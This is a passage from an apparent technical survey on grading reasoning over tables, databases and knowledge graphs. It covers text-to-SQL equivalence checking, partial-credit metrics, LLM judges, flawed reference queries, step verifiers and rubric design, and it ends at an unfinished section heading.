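Researchers encountered accidental matches well before large language models. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) studies systems that answer questions about Wikipedia tables by writing small programs. In one example, a table lists an athlete's results at five competitions, and the question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The correct program finds the rows with a first place, takes the last of them and returns its venue, Thailand. Another program picks the row with the longest time and also returns Thailand, because a relay takes longer than a 400-metre race. A third takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts 1 and returns the venue for 2007, which is also Thailand.

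Pasupat and Liang called such programs "spurious". These programs were a problem for training as well as scoring. The systems learned from questions and answers alone, so without a reference program, a spurious program looked like a good example. A more expressive programming language made the problem worse because it allowed more ways to reach the right answer by accident.

To solve this, they generated altered versions of each table, chose the ones that would best separate the candidate programs, and paid crowd workers to answer the question on those versions. They then dropped the programs whose answers differed from the workers' answers, which removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

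*FinQA* (2021) is a benchmark of 8,281 questions about financial reports, each with a reference program written by experts. It has one score for the result, called execution accuracy, and another for the calculation that produced it, called program accuracy. The system that won the FinQA challenge, described in *A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning* (2022), scored 71.93% for results and 67.03% for programs.

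That gap of 4.9 points doesn't reliably measure the share of accidental answers. Two financial professionals hired to answer 200 of FinQA's questions averaged 91.16% for results and 87.49% for programs, and luck probably doesn't explain the 3.7-point difference. More likely, some of their programs were valid but didn't match the reference, or some references were wrong. Running queries on more databases avoids penalizing valid alternatives, because equivalent queries return the same result on every database even if they are written differently.

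### Searching for a database that separates two queries

No algorithm can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they return the same results on all possible databases. Klopfenstein and colleagues' tool, SpotIt, therefore searches only small databases. It starts with one row per table and treats every cell as an unknown. It translates each query into logical constraints on what the query would return, adds the constraint that the two results differ, and passes these constraints to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy them all.

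If one query selects IDs above 1 and another selects IDs above 2, the solver finds a single row with the ID 2, which only the first query returns. If no values make the results differ, the queries are equivalent on databases with one row per table, and SpotIt tries again with two rows, then three, up to five. Searches beyond three rows found few further differences.

The translation into constraints is approximate for some SQL operations, so the solver can produce a database on which the queries actually agree. SpotIt checks for this by running both queries on the new database in an ordinary database system. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples passed this check.

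Klopfenstein and colleagues took the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for 1,533 BIRD questions and ran SpotIt on those that had passed the standard test. SpotIt couldn't translate about 3% to 6% of these, and they were still counted as correct. The systems' accuracy was 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower than on the standard test.

Some of these counterexamples are databases that would never exist. In one BIRD question about a football team's average speed of play, the generated query uses SQL's averaging function, while the reference divides the sum by the number of rows. Their results differ only if a speed is missing, and BIRD's data has no missing speeds. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds realistic limits to the search. It first collects regularities from the test database, such as each column's range and which columns have no missing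 values. GPT-5.1 then judges whether each regularity would hold for other data of the same kind, and it kept 1,916 of 6,264.

The judging step matters because the test data can be misleading. One question asks about districts where the average income exceeds 8,000, and the two queries differ on whether to include exactly 8,000. The lowest income in the test database is 8,110, so both income conditions select the same districts. A rule that incomes can't fall below 8,110 would have hidden a real difference between the queries.

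Tremante and colleagues ran the search with and without these limits on the same ten systems. The table shows the five systems with the highest execution accuracy and, in brackets, each one's rank among the ten.

| System | Execution accuracy | SpotIt, without the limits | SpotIt+, with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32% (1) | 60.10% (3) | 63.43% (2) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2) | 60.89% (1) | 63.56% (1) |
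| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3) | 56.91% (6) | 60.56% (5) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4) | 60.50% (2) | 63.17% (3) |
| CSC-7B | 69.17% (5) | 59.91% (4) | 62.26% (4) |

The limits removed between a quarter and a third of the mismatches, but every system still scored 6.1 to 8.8 points below its execution accuracy. The rankings also changed less, though GenaSQL-2 still overtook CSC-32B by only two queries out of 1,533.

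There is less evidence on stronger models and harder databases. Klopfenstein and colleagues also tried SpotIt on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, where GPT-5 passed the standard test on 57. SpotIt could translate only 29 of those 57 pairs, and it found a separating database for 8 of the 29. For OmniSQL, a specialised text-to-SQL model, it found one for 16 of 28 pairs.

A situation absent from today's data may also arise next month. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, give the example of a January sales report. A company might subtract refunds from sales in the month it pays them or in the month of the original sale. Both rules give the same January figure if there have been no refunds, but different figures once a customer returns a January purchase in February.

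Zhu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of a query and a business definition that the query did not follow. In 63 of them (44%), the query still gave the right figure on the current data. Eight small test databases, chosen to bring out differences between possible definitions, exposed the mismatch in 137 of the 144 pairs. Zhu and colleagues wrote the definitions themselves, so 44% isn't an estimate for real companies. But the result suggests that a few well-chosen databases can catch most errors of a known kind.

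### Partial credit

SpotIt makes the pass mark harder to reach. Other researchers want to replace it with a scale, because execution accuracy treats a query that misses one row like a query that returns nonsense. Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *SQLMorph*, compare results cell by cell and define

execution precision = matching cells / cells in the generated result

execution recall = matching cells / cells in the reference result

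They combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the question asks for people in Sales who earn more than 50,000, and the correct answer is Ana and Ben. A query without the salary condition also returns Dev, who works in Sales but earns 50,000 or less. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.8.

If the question asks for the *number* of people instead, the same mistake produces 3 where the reference has 2. The only cell is wrong, so the score is 0. On the original table, without Dev, the query scores 1 either way. Partial credit therefore measures how close the result is to the reference, not how serious the reasoning mistake is. An experiment by Malekpour and colleagues is consistent with this. They inserted single errors into correct queries and found that dropping a column lowered F1 by 28 points on average,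 while swapping one summary function for another, such as an average for a sum, lowered it by all 100.

The scores are more useful for diagnosing failures. One BIRD question asks for the names and "full street address" of certain schools. The system MAC-SQL returned the name, street, city and postcode. Many readers would prefer this answer to the reference, which has only the name and street, but execution accuracy gave it 0 because the results differ. Its recall of 1 and precision of 0.5 show that it found everything in the reference and added two columns.

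Such near misses are not typical. Malekpour and colleagues looked at 410 BIRD questions that three systems all failed. On average, the systems recovered only 16% to 21% of the reference cells.

### Asking a language model whether two queries are equivalent

An LLM judge can consider what the user wanted, so it may accept a harmless extra column but still reject a query that is missing a condition. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 80 pairs of equivalent queries and 80 pairs of non-equivalent ones. It correctly classified 61.25% of the equivalent pairs and 90% of the non-equivalent ones. They then rewrote nested queries into a simpler form and prompted the model to imagine a small database, work out both queries' results, and repeat the exercise with altered data. Accuracy rose to 95% on equivalent pairs but fell to 83.75% on non-equivalent ones, so the judge would accept about one in six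 wrong queries.

The same kind of prompt led a newer model to make the opposite error, rejecting correct queries. Alrashed and colleagues, at Google, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of 51 queries that themselves call a language model, for instance to decide whether a film review is positive. It rejected all 14 faulty queries, including the one without DISTINCT, which it caught by considering a hypothetical database with duplicates. It also rejected 12 of the 37 correct queries.

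Execution accuracy was even worse for these queries, accepting only 12 of the 37 correct ones. Two prompts with the same meaning can return slightly different rows; one might return 9 positive reviews and the other 11. Alrashed and colleagues got the best results by having the judge assess the ordinary SQL in each query separately from the calls to the language model. The judge then accepted 36 of the 37 correct queries and rejected 13 of the 14 faulty ones. The sample is small, and these error rates may not hold for the ordinary queries that nearly all text-to-SQL benchmarks use.

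A judge that imagines a small database is doing an informal version of SpotIt's search. But SpotIt runs both queries on the database it finds, while the judge can be wrong about what the queries would return on the one it imagines.

### When the reference query is wrong

Execution accuracy, SpotIt and SQLMorph all measure agreement with the reference query. If the reference is wrong, a stricter test can make the score less accurate.

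| | Reference correct | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Generated query correct** | Passes both the standard and the stricter test | May pass the standard test by luck, but fails the stricter one |
| **Generated query wrong** | May pass the standard test by luck, but fails the stricter one | Passes both if it contains the same mistake |

One BIRD question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a protein test. The codes "-" and "+-" both mean the result is not abnormal. The annotator tried to exclude both by writing `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, but SQL treats a standalone string like this as false, so the reference query excludes only "-". A generated query that excluded both codes returned the same birthday on BIRD's database and passed. SpotIt found a database on which the two queries return different results, so it marked the correct query wrong. All ten systems'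 queries differed from this reference.

Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 mismatches for CSC-32B. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference was wrong. CSC-32B had lost 12.5 points under SpotIt, so if the sample is representative, only about 3 of those points reflect real mistakes. Faulty references were even more common among the 36 questions where all ten systems passed the standard test but failed the stricter one. Of these questions, 31 had a faulty reference, 3 were ambiguous, and the systems were wrong on only 2.

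They also suggest that even a perfect system might not score much above 80% on BIRD's standard test, because at least nine of the ten systems failed it on each of 294 questions (19%). This is more speculative, because systems also fail together on questions that are simply hard.

Jin and Zhu audited the annotations using an agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, that runs its own queries to check each example and writes a report. Two of the researchers independently reviewed everything it flagged, and the team then looked for the same mistakes elsewhere and added errors from an earlier audit. They found problems in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

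The most common problem in both benchmarks was misunderstanding the data. The BIRD database on student clubs can have several budget rows for one event, but some reference queries don't add them up. Other errors come from missing background knowledge. In Formula 1 results, "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished a lap behind the leader, but an annotator counted these drivers as not finishing. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one query gives a location's latitude and longitude in the wrong order.

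These rates include ambiguous questions and incorrect background notes as well as wrong reference queries. A closer estimate of the share of wrong reference queries comes from a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's development set, which Jin and Zhu corrected by hand. They changed 48 examples and rewrote the reference query in 41 of them. The Spider 2.0 figure describes an older version of the benchmark, because its makers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy.

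They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions of the 100 examples. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. These are some of the largest changes in rank:

| System | Rank on original examples | Rank on corrected examples |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |

The average move was five places. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Sampling can't explain the moves, since the examples were the same apart from the corrections. But with only 100 examples, one or two can decide a place in the middle of the ranking, so the corrected ranking is not reliable for the whole of BIRD.

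CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after Jin and Zhu revised the examples. It gained 12 marks on examples where they changed only the reference query, and for 11 of these its original query had already been right. In 5 of the 12, the annotator had left DISTINCT out of a count. SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, had made the same mistake on two of those five questions and lost both marks once the reference was corrected. CHESS gained its other 14 marks on examples where Jin and Zhu had also reworded the question or its background notes, so some of its improvement may be due to clearer questions.

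These findings also weaken Dutta and Moharir's estimate of how often correct answers on BIRD come from faulty queries, because a correct query would have failed their check wherever the reference was wrong.

Besides correcting references, Jin and Zhu had to change the database for 6 of the 100 examples, because wrong queries still returned the right result. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the original reference sorted them character by character. That works while every lap takes less than ten minutes, but it puts a lap of 11 minutes before one of 2 minutes, because "1" comes before "2". No lap in the data was that long, so Jin and Zhu added a driver who took 11 minutes.

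## Can each reasoning step be checked against the data?

A computer can't run a written rationale the way it runs a query, so a grader has to split the rationale into steps. The grader then usually looks up the cells each step cites, redoes any calculation, scores each step and combines the scores. A model that scores the steps is called a step verifier, or a process reward model when researchers use its scores to train another model or to choose among several responses.

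Suppose a rationale about the two regions misreads South's February revenue as 25 instead of 20.

| Step | Check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| North's revenue was 40 and 35 | Both cells match | 1 |
| North's total is 75 | 40 + 35 = 75 | 1 |
| South's revenue was 30 and 25 | The table has 30 and 20 | 0 |
| South's total is 55 | 30 + 25 = 55, but the true total is 50 | 1 or 0 |
| North had more revenue | True with either total | 1 |

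The fourth step passes if the verifier grades inference validity, because the sum follows from the step before it, but it fails if the verifier checks the total against the table. The average is 0.8 if the step passes and 0.6 if it fails.

Checking lookups and sums also can't show whether revenue was the right column to use, because a rationale that added up units instead would pass every check.

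### Following a path through a knowledge graph

Reasoning steps are easiest to check against a knowledge graph because it already stores each fact separately, as a triple of two things and the relation between them. An answer that needs several facts corresponds to a path through the graph. For example, the path to Justin Bieber's brother goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy, and then to Jeremy's other son, Jaxon.

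Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, used such paths to grade models that answered from memory. They prompted the models to reason in a fixed format, with one fact per step. For each step, a program searched Freebase, a graph with about 126 million triples, for the triple closest in meaning. The match score was the average of three numbers, one for the similarity in meaning and one for how well each of the triple's two names matched the text of the step. They counted a step that scored below 0.7 as a factual error.

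The program then checked that each step started where the previous one ended and that the path reached the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call a rationale that passes all these checks "faithful", although the checks don't test what determined the model's answer. For partial credit, they measured edit distance, which is based on how many changes would turn the model's path into the reference path.

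They tested six models on 3,234 questions from two benchmarks. The best model, ChatGPT, scored 49.85 for answers and 37.13 for reasoning on ComplexWebQuestions. On GrailQA, which is harder, it scored 23.69 for answers and 4.17 for reasoning. The gap between answer and reasoning scores, averaged across the six models, was about 16 points on each benchmark.

Nguyen and colleagues' ComplexWebQuestions results don't support their conclusion that the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning score grows with model size. ChatGPT's gap was 12.72 points, slightly smaller than the 13.14 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gap does tend to grow with model size on GrailQA, but every model's reasoning score there was below 5, so the gap mostly reflects answer accuracy.

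The models were much better at recognising a valid path than at writing one. Vicuna-33B distinguished valid paths from corrupted ones 92.79% of the time, but its reasoning score on ComplexWebQuestions was 15.92, the lowest of the six models.

Two human experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses. The program accepted 83.88% of the rationales that the experts accepted and rejected 96.01% of those they rejected. It was therefore stricter than the experts, which makes the gap look larger than it is. This is partly because no graph is complete, so the program counts a true statement as an error if the graph doesn't contain it.

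Later work has kept the idea of matching steps to triples but usually gives the model access to the graph. In *KG-TRACES* (2025), the model labels each step as taken from the graph or inferred, and an LLM judge checks whether the supplied paths support each claim. For 188 of 1,628 questions (11.5%), however, none of the system's three most likely predicted paths could be followed in the graph.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) classifies answers by whether they come directly from the graph, from the model using its own knowledge to choose among candidates supplied by the graph, or from the model's memory alone. This separates reasoning over the data from recall. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) trains a model on medical questions, using the match between its reasoning and the graph as a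 reward.

### Checking table steps with code

Facts in a table have to be pieced together. The number 40 means little without its row and column headings, and a single reasoning step may add up dozens of cells. In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) tested how well step verifiers handle this on four table benchmarks. The best was GenPRM, which analyses a step in prose, then writes and runs Python code to test it, and judges the step on both.

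They labelled all 1,916 steps in 300 rationales by hand. Of these, 1,366 were correct, so a verifier that always answered "correct" would score 71%. The table shows the share of steps that each verifier classified correctly.

| Verifier | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 7B, prose only | 80.99% | 80.29% | 71.58% | 75.00% |
| GenPRM 7B, with code | 91.38% | 90.13% | 77.58% | 84.93% |
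| GenPRM 32B, prose only | 84.79% | 87.50% | 79.80% | 80.92% |
| GenPRM 32B, with code | 93.71% | 94.72% | 83.22% | 85.71% |
| LLM judge, 32B | 90.29% | 88.56% | 81.60% | 84.82% |

Using code cut the larger verifier's error rate from 15.2% to 6.3% on WikiTableQuestions, but only from 20.2% to 16.8% on CRT, which has more complex questions. An ordinary LLM judge of the same size came within two points of the code-using verifier on both CRT and SciTab. Tang and colleagues trained the 7B verifier on questions from WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, which may partly explain why it did better on those two.

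They also examined 60 steps on which GenPRM's verdicts with and without code differed, and the verdict with code was right in 43. Code helped with counting, adding and comparing numbers, and with fetching a particular row or column. It failed when the program printed most of the table, leaving the model to find the relevant cell by reading, or when the program got row numbers wrong by counting the header as a row in some places but not in others. Checking with code was also slower, taking the 32B verifier about 2.7 times as long on WikiTableQuestions.

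### Did the rationale use the right part of the table?

Running code gives a reliable result for the cells the verifier chooses, but the verifier still has to judge whether those cells answer the question. Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *TATTOO*, found that existing verifiers are bad at this. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer questions from the table benchmark TableBench 32 times each. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a 72-billion-parameter verifier developed for mathematics, then chose the response with the best step scores, a procedure called best-of-N selection (here, N = 32).

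Human experts classified the errors in 500 of the chosen responses that had wrong answers. In 47.7% of them, the error was in finding the right part of the table, and in 34.3% it was in using that part. Only 12.0% were reasoning errors that didn't involve the table. The first two categories are hard to separate, since Zou and colleagues count a mistaken unit as a retrieval error and a miscalculation as an error in using the data. But together they make up 82% of the errors.

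One question was about the average prominence of mountains above a certain height in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The model focused on the country and elevation columns and left out prominence, but the verifier marked this step correct.

To test whether the verifier checked retrieval at all, Zou and colleagues took 500 responses and replaced the part of the table that the model had retrieved with a random part of the same table. The distribution of scores barely changed. A likely reason is that the verifier was built for mathematics. Tang and colleagues point out that most of the information in a mathematics problem is relevant, whereas a table can contain many cells unrelated to the question.

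Verifiers also had trouble with steps that used data retrieved much earlier in the rationale. Pasting the retrieved part of the table before each such step improved selections, but this works only if the retrieved part is correct.

Zou and colleagues' verifier, TaTToo, has 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 60,000 examples whose steps an LLM judge had labelled. The judge labelled each retrieval step according to whether the retrieved part of the table suited the question. Before each step that uses retrieved data, they inserted the correct part of the table, replacing the model's choice by hand if necessary. They also replaced arithmetic and lookups in the example checks with calls to tools that run code or fetch cells. A second round of training rewarded the verifier for correct verdicts, confidence in those verdicts and proper use of the tools' output.

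The table shows the accuracy of the answers that different methods chose from 32 responses.

| Method | Numerical reasoning | Fact checking | Data analysis | WikiTableQuestions | MMQA (several tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.5% | 77.4% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 20.1% |
| GenPRM 32B | 74.2% | 79.4% | 30.7% | 73.1% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 75.3% | 79.8% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
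| TaTToo 8B | 78.1% | 82.0% | 34.3% | 74.9% | 30.5% |

TaTToo beat the 72B verifier by 1.9 to 2.8 points with a ninth of the parameters. The reward for using tools seems to matter, because without it TaTToo scored 74.6%, 76.3% and 30.3% on the first three tasks, below the 72B verifier on each. These figures measure final-answer accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that TaTToo scores individual steps more accurately.

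People find steps hard to score too. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Table to Cell*, had people label steps from table rationales as correct or incorrect, and 46.9% of the labels were "unsure". On the remaining steps, an LLM judge agreed with the human label 73.2% of the time, compared with 93.0% on whether a particular cell was relevant to the question. A step can be wrong in several ways at once, whereas relevance is a yes-or-no question about one cell. On two of the paper's eight benchmarks, where the steps were mostly short classifications or routine arithmetic, agreement was higher for steps than for cell relevance.

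Grading the choice of cells separately may therefore be better. *MERIT* (2026), a training method for models that read images of tables, requires the model to list the cells it used. It compares this list with reference cells using an F1 score, and scores the calculation and the answer separately. On the revenue question, a rationale that cited the four unit cells would get 0 for its choice of cells, even though all its lookups and sums were correct. However, someone has to supply the reference cells, and a question may have more than one suitable set.

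Kwok and colleagues use a verifier that measures what share of the model's attention to the table falls on the cells listed in a plan as necessary for the step, rather than relying on the model's own list. Attention here means the internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes. They describe this measure as a proxy for grounding, not a full explanation of what caused the answer.

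### Combining the scores

The main objection to step verification for tables is that high step scores don't reliably indicate correct answers. Tang and colleagues grouped responses on TabFact and SciTab by their average step score from the 7B verifier, and found that a higher average didn't necessarily mean higher answer accuracy.

Tang and colleagues reply that the problem lies mainly in averaging, because an average treats every step as equally important. Here are two rationales for the revenue question:

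- **A:** North had 40 in January. North had 35 in February. South had 30 in January. South had 20 in February. South had more. (Scores: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)
- **B:** North had 75. South had 50. North was ahead by 35. (Scores: 1, 1, 0)

A's only error makes its answer wrong. B gets the size of North's lead wrong (it was 25), but this is harmless because North was still ahead. A's step scores average 0.8 and B's average 0.67, so a system that picks the higher average picks the wrong answer. Other ways of combining the scores give different results.

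| Rule | A (wrong answer) | B (right answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Multiply the scores | 0 | 0 |
| Average, with the last step counting double | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Average over the steps that the answer depends on | 0.80 | 1.00 |

B ranks first only under the last rule, which requires knowing which steps the answer depends on. Counting the last step double would also rank B first if B's error were in the first step instead of the last, because B would then score 0.75.

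Tang and colleagues tried a version of this, giving more weight to the final steps. It raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by 3.56 points on WikiTableQuestions, 1.14 on TabFact, 4.55 on CRT and 2.69 on SciTab. These gains support their explanation, but they could also come from checking answers more than reasoning, because the final steps usually contain the answer. There was still much room for improvement. On CRT, at least one of the eight responses was correct for 71% of questions, but choosing by the 32B verifier's average score gave 56.0% accuracy, slightly less than a majority vote. The extra 4.55 points would bring it to about 61%.

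Averaging works less well for tables than for mathematics, partly because the steps depend less on one another. In a derivation, one error tends to make the later steps wrong too. Tang and colleagues labelled the steps in 100 rationales from each benchmark and found a correct step after a wrong one in 14 from WikiTableQuestions, 37 from CRT and 50 from SciTab.

The two examples of misleading averages illustrate different problems. The question in the first is how many racing teams had at least three drivers. The rationale gives the correct number of drivers for each of the six teams, but then gives the number of qualifying teams as four instead of five. Seven of its eight steps are correct, so its average score is 0.875 even though its answer is wrong. That score is clearly too high, because the wrong step is the one that answers the question.

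In the second example, the question is which of two opinion polls a candidate led by a larger margin. The rationale uses figures from polls published on other dates to calculate both margins. Four of its five steps are wrong, but it picks the right poll. Tang and colleagues say that its score of 0.2 is too low. That is true if the aim is to predict whether the answer is correct, but the score seems about right for grading the reasoning, since the model got the answer by reading the wrong rows. A weak correlation with answer accuracy is therefore not always a fault in a step verifier.

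Other researchers combine scores in ways that make errors harder to offset. *CAPER* (2026), a paper on text-to-SQL, describes the conventional method as multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A single bad step then lowers the whole score, but so does having more steps. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a rationale of 5 steps scores 0.77 and one of 20 steps scores 0.36.

*SCPRM* (2026) deals with the same problem in knowledge graphs. It uses the term "risk compensation" for later correct steps making up for earlier wrong ones. Its verifier scores each step given the steps before it and accumulates the scores along the path. On medical, legal and general questions, this improved the ranking of correct answers by an average of only 1.18% over strong alternatives.

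In *V-tableR1*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images of tables while a second model, the critic, scores its reasoning from 0 to 1. They judge the answer separately and combine the two results at the end. A correct answer earns a bonus if the reasoning score is very high and loses some credit if it is very low. The critic learned to spot errors by training on sound rationales that another model had deliberately altered by changing cell positions and values.

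A benchmark can report the scores separately, unlike a system that must combine them to choose one response. Nwadike and colleagues propose reporting answer accuracy alongside the share of valid steps and the share of rationales with no failed step.

### Finding flaws behind correct answers

Step verification is most useful when the final answer is correct, because checking the answer already catches the other cases. But the verifier's flags are also least reliable there, because flawed steps are rarer behind correct answers. For example, if a verifier catches 80% of flawed steps and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, most of its flags will be wrong when fewer than about 2.4% of steps are flawed.

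| Per 1,000 steps | 290 flawed steps | 20 flawed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps flagged | 232 | 16 |
| Sound steps flagged | 14 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 94% | 45% |

The first column has about the same share of flawed steps as Tang and colleagues' sample, which included wrong answers. The second uses an assumed share for correct answers alone. The verifier is equally good in both columns, but more than half of its flags in the second are false alarms. High accuracy on a mix of correct and wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can find the flawed steps behind correct answers.

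The best expert evidence on this comes from engineering problems, not from tables. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 templates for problems in areas such as fluid mechanics and quality control. Each template is a program that generates a problem and calculates every intermediate value in the reference solution. One check searches the response for those values, and another recalculates any arithmetic the response shows. An LLM judge then reviews the steps that the arithmetic check didn't flag.

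To test these checks, 15 engineering experts labelled every step in 300 responses from five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In responses that reached the correct answer, the judge flagged 15 steps as errors, and the experts agreed on only 7 of them. With so few flags, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. The judge was more reliable across all responses, where 64% of its flags were real errors. The arithmetic check had already removed the most obvious mistakes, so the judge's task was harder than it would have been without that check.

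Step verifiers did worse. Gull and colleagues tested three, including the 72B mathematics verifier that Zou and colleagues had used. When even the best of them flagged a step in a correct answer, the flag was false three times out of four.

The arithmetic check and the judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps behind correct answers. Nearly all of these flaws (175 of 178) were calculation errors. When the arithmetic check flagged a calculation, it was usually right. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags on responses from 11 other models. The check flagged at least one calculation in 23.2% of the correct answers from Qwen3-235B, 14.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.6% of those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These rates don't rank the models fairly, because the check has more calculations to test when a model shows more of its arithmetic.

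Like comparing paths in a knowledge graph, checking for intermediate values can penalize a valid method that differs from the reference solution. One problem is to find the vorticity of a fluid (a measure of how it rotates) at a certain point. The reference solution calculates two derivatives at that point and combines them. One response validly combined the formulas first and got the right answer in a single calculation, so it contained only one of the three expected values.

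Because the experts found almost no conceptual errors behind correct answers, Gull and colleagues introduced their own by misstating a rule or formula in each of 60 sound steps, without changing any numbers. The automatic checks caught none of these, and each of the four LLM judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

Misread cells should be easier to catch than the planted errors, since a program can compare every quoted value with the table. But the units rationale is more like the planted errors, because its numbers are all correct and the error is in an unstated rule.

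## How are rubrics for reasoning over data written and scored?

Someone who knows what the question requires can catch a mistake like the one in the units rationale by writing down the correct rule in advance and having a grader look for it. A rubric is a list of such criteria, with marks for each.

Rubrics matter most in open-ended analysis, where no single reference answer exists. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for data engineering and data analysis, includes a task to compare a company's four sales regions over three years, find the best combination of region and customer group, and recommend where to expand. Two competent analysts could define "best" differently, make different recommendations and both deserve high marks.

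### A rubric for the revenue question

Even a question with one right answer can have several good rationales. Here is a short rubric for the question of which region had more revenue. Its last two columns show the marks for the rationale that compares units and for one that adds up revenue but misreads South's February figure as 25.

| Criterion | Marks available | Compares units | Misreads one cell |
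|---|---|---|---|
| Every figure quoted from the table is correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The method establishes which region had more revenue | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All arithmetic is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The final answer matches the rationale's conclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **4** |

The second criterion needs a note on which methods to accept:

- adding up each region's revenue
- showing that North had more revenue in both months (40 against 30, then 35 against 20)
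- working out that every unit brought in 5, then multiplying by the units sold

Without this note, a grader who expects to see two totals might fail the month-by-month comparison, which is valid and needs no addition.

The weights matter too, because both rationales would score 3 out of 4 if each criterion were worth one mark. Doubling the marks for the method puts the units rationale behind at 3 out of 5, which is still generous for reasoning that never uses the revenue column. A stricter author could give no marks to a rationale that fails the second criterion.

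This rubric only works for one question. A general rubric might check that the figures are accurate, the steps are in a sensible order and the response answers the question. An author can write it once and use it for every question, but the units rationale would probably get full marks under it. Task-specific criteria catch the mistake because their author has already solved the problem.

Rubric authors also have to choose between yes/no items and a scale, such as 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning. A scale takes less work and allows for degrees of quality, but two responses that both get a 3 may have quite different faults. Yes/no items show which criterion a response failed.

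### Several accepted methods in DAComp

DAComp has 100 open-ended analysis tasks. For each one, a model explores a database by writing code and then produces a report. Experts wrote a separate rubric for every task, with at least three annotators working on each.

The rubric divides the task into requirements, and each requirement into sub-requirements. Each sub-requirement has one or more "paths", which are methods the experts accept, and each path has its own marked items. On average, a task has 3.1 requirements, 5.7 sub-requirements, 12.7 paths and 22.4 items, or about two accepted methods per sub-requirement.

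The rubric for the regional sales task has 15 marks. One sub-requirement is to analyse market penetration, meaning how strong each region is in each customer group. These are the items for the path that measures penetration by share of sales:

| Item | What it tests | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Defines and calculates the share, by year and as a three-year average | Completeness | 1 |
| Matches the experts' figures, such as an average of about 29.72% for consumers in the West | Accuracy | 2 |
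| Draws at least three valid conclusions about market position | Insightfulness | 1 |

Another path measures penetration by number of orders and has different items. An LLM judge picks the path that best matches the report and applies only the items on that path. The rubric score is the marks earned divided by the marks available.

Lei and colleagues required the rubric writers to run the whole analysis themselves before writing any criteria. Two paths had to use different methods, so analysing only some provinces could not count as an alternative to analysing all of them. The writers also had to avoid vague words such as "good" and "relatively comprehensive".

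In an example from the judge's instructions, the average price of the diamonds in a dataset is about $3,932, and a report satisfies the rubric item if it gives a figure between $3,900 and $4,000. An item with several parts passes only if every part does. Some items describe a fault, such as using invented data, and carry negative marks.

No list of accepted methods can be complete, so the rubrics become less specific as the questions become more open. If a question has one correct number, the rubric states it. If analysts could calculate a figure in several equivalent ways, the rubric gives the required steps as an outline of a program. For the most open questions, it gives only principles: the method should suit the question, the model should apply it correctly, and the conclusions should follow from the results. These principles would allow either a regression or a machine-learning model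 to be used to look for the main causes of an outcome.

Lei and colleagues also sampled reports from five language models and confirmed that the listed paths covered every strategy the reports used. A newer model may use a different one. Its marks would then depend on the judge's own view of what counts as sound, and a detailed rubric is meant to limit that discretion.

In one of their examples, a model had to select records by education requirement. It searched only the column for these requirements and missed those in the job descriptions, so it found 9,073 records instead of 11,838 and got 1 mark out of 4. But marks for routine steps can hide a serious error, as with the units rationale. In another example, a model analysing sales channels calculated the average price as a simple average, when it should have given more weight to larger sales. It got 5 out of 6, even though Lei and colleagues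 say the mistake undermines any recommendation about prices.

Some items are also easier to satisfy than they look. The regional sales rubric gives 2 marks for an expansion plan that covers priorities, steps with measurable targets, risks and a timeline. A generic business plan could include all of these whatever the data showed.

### Comparison with five baseline reports

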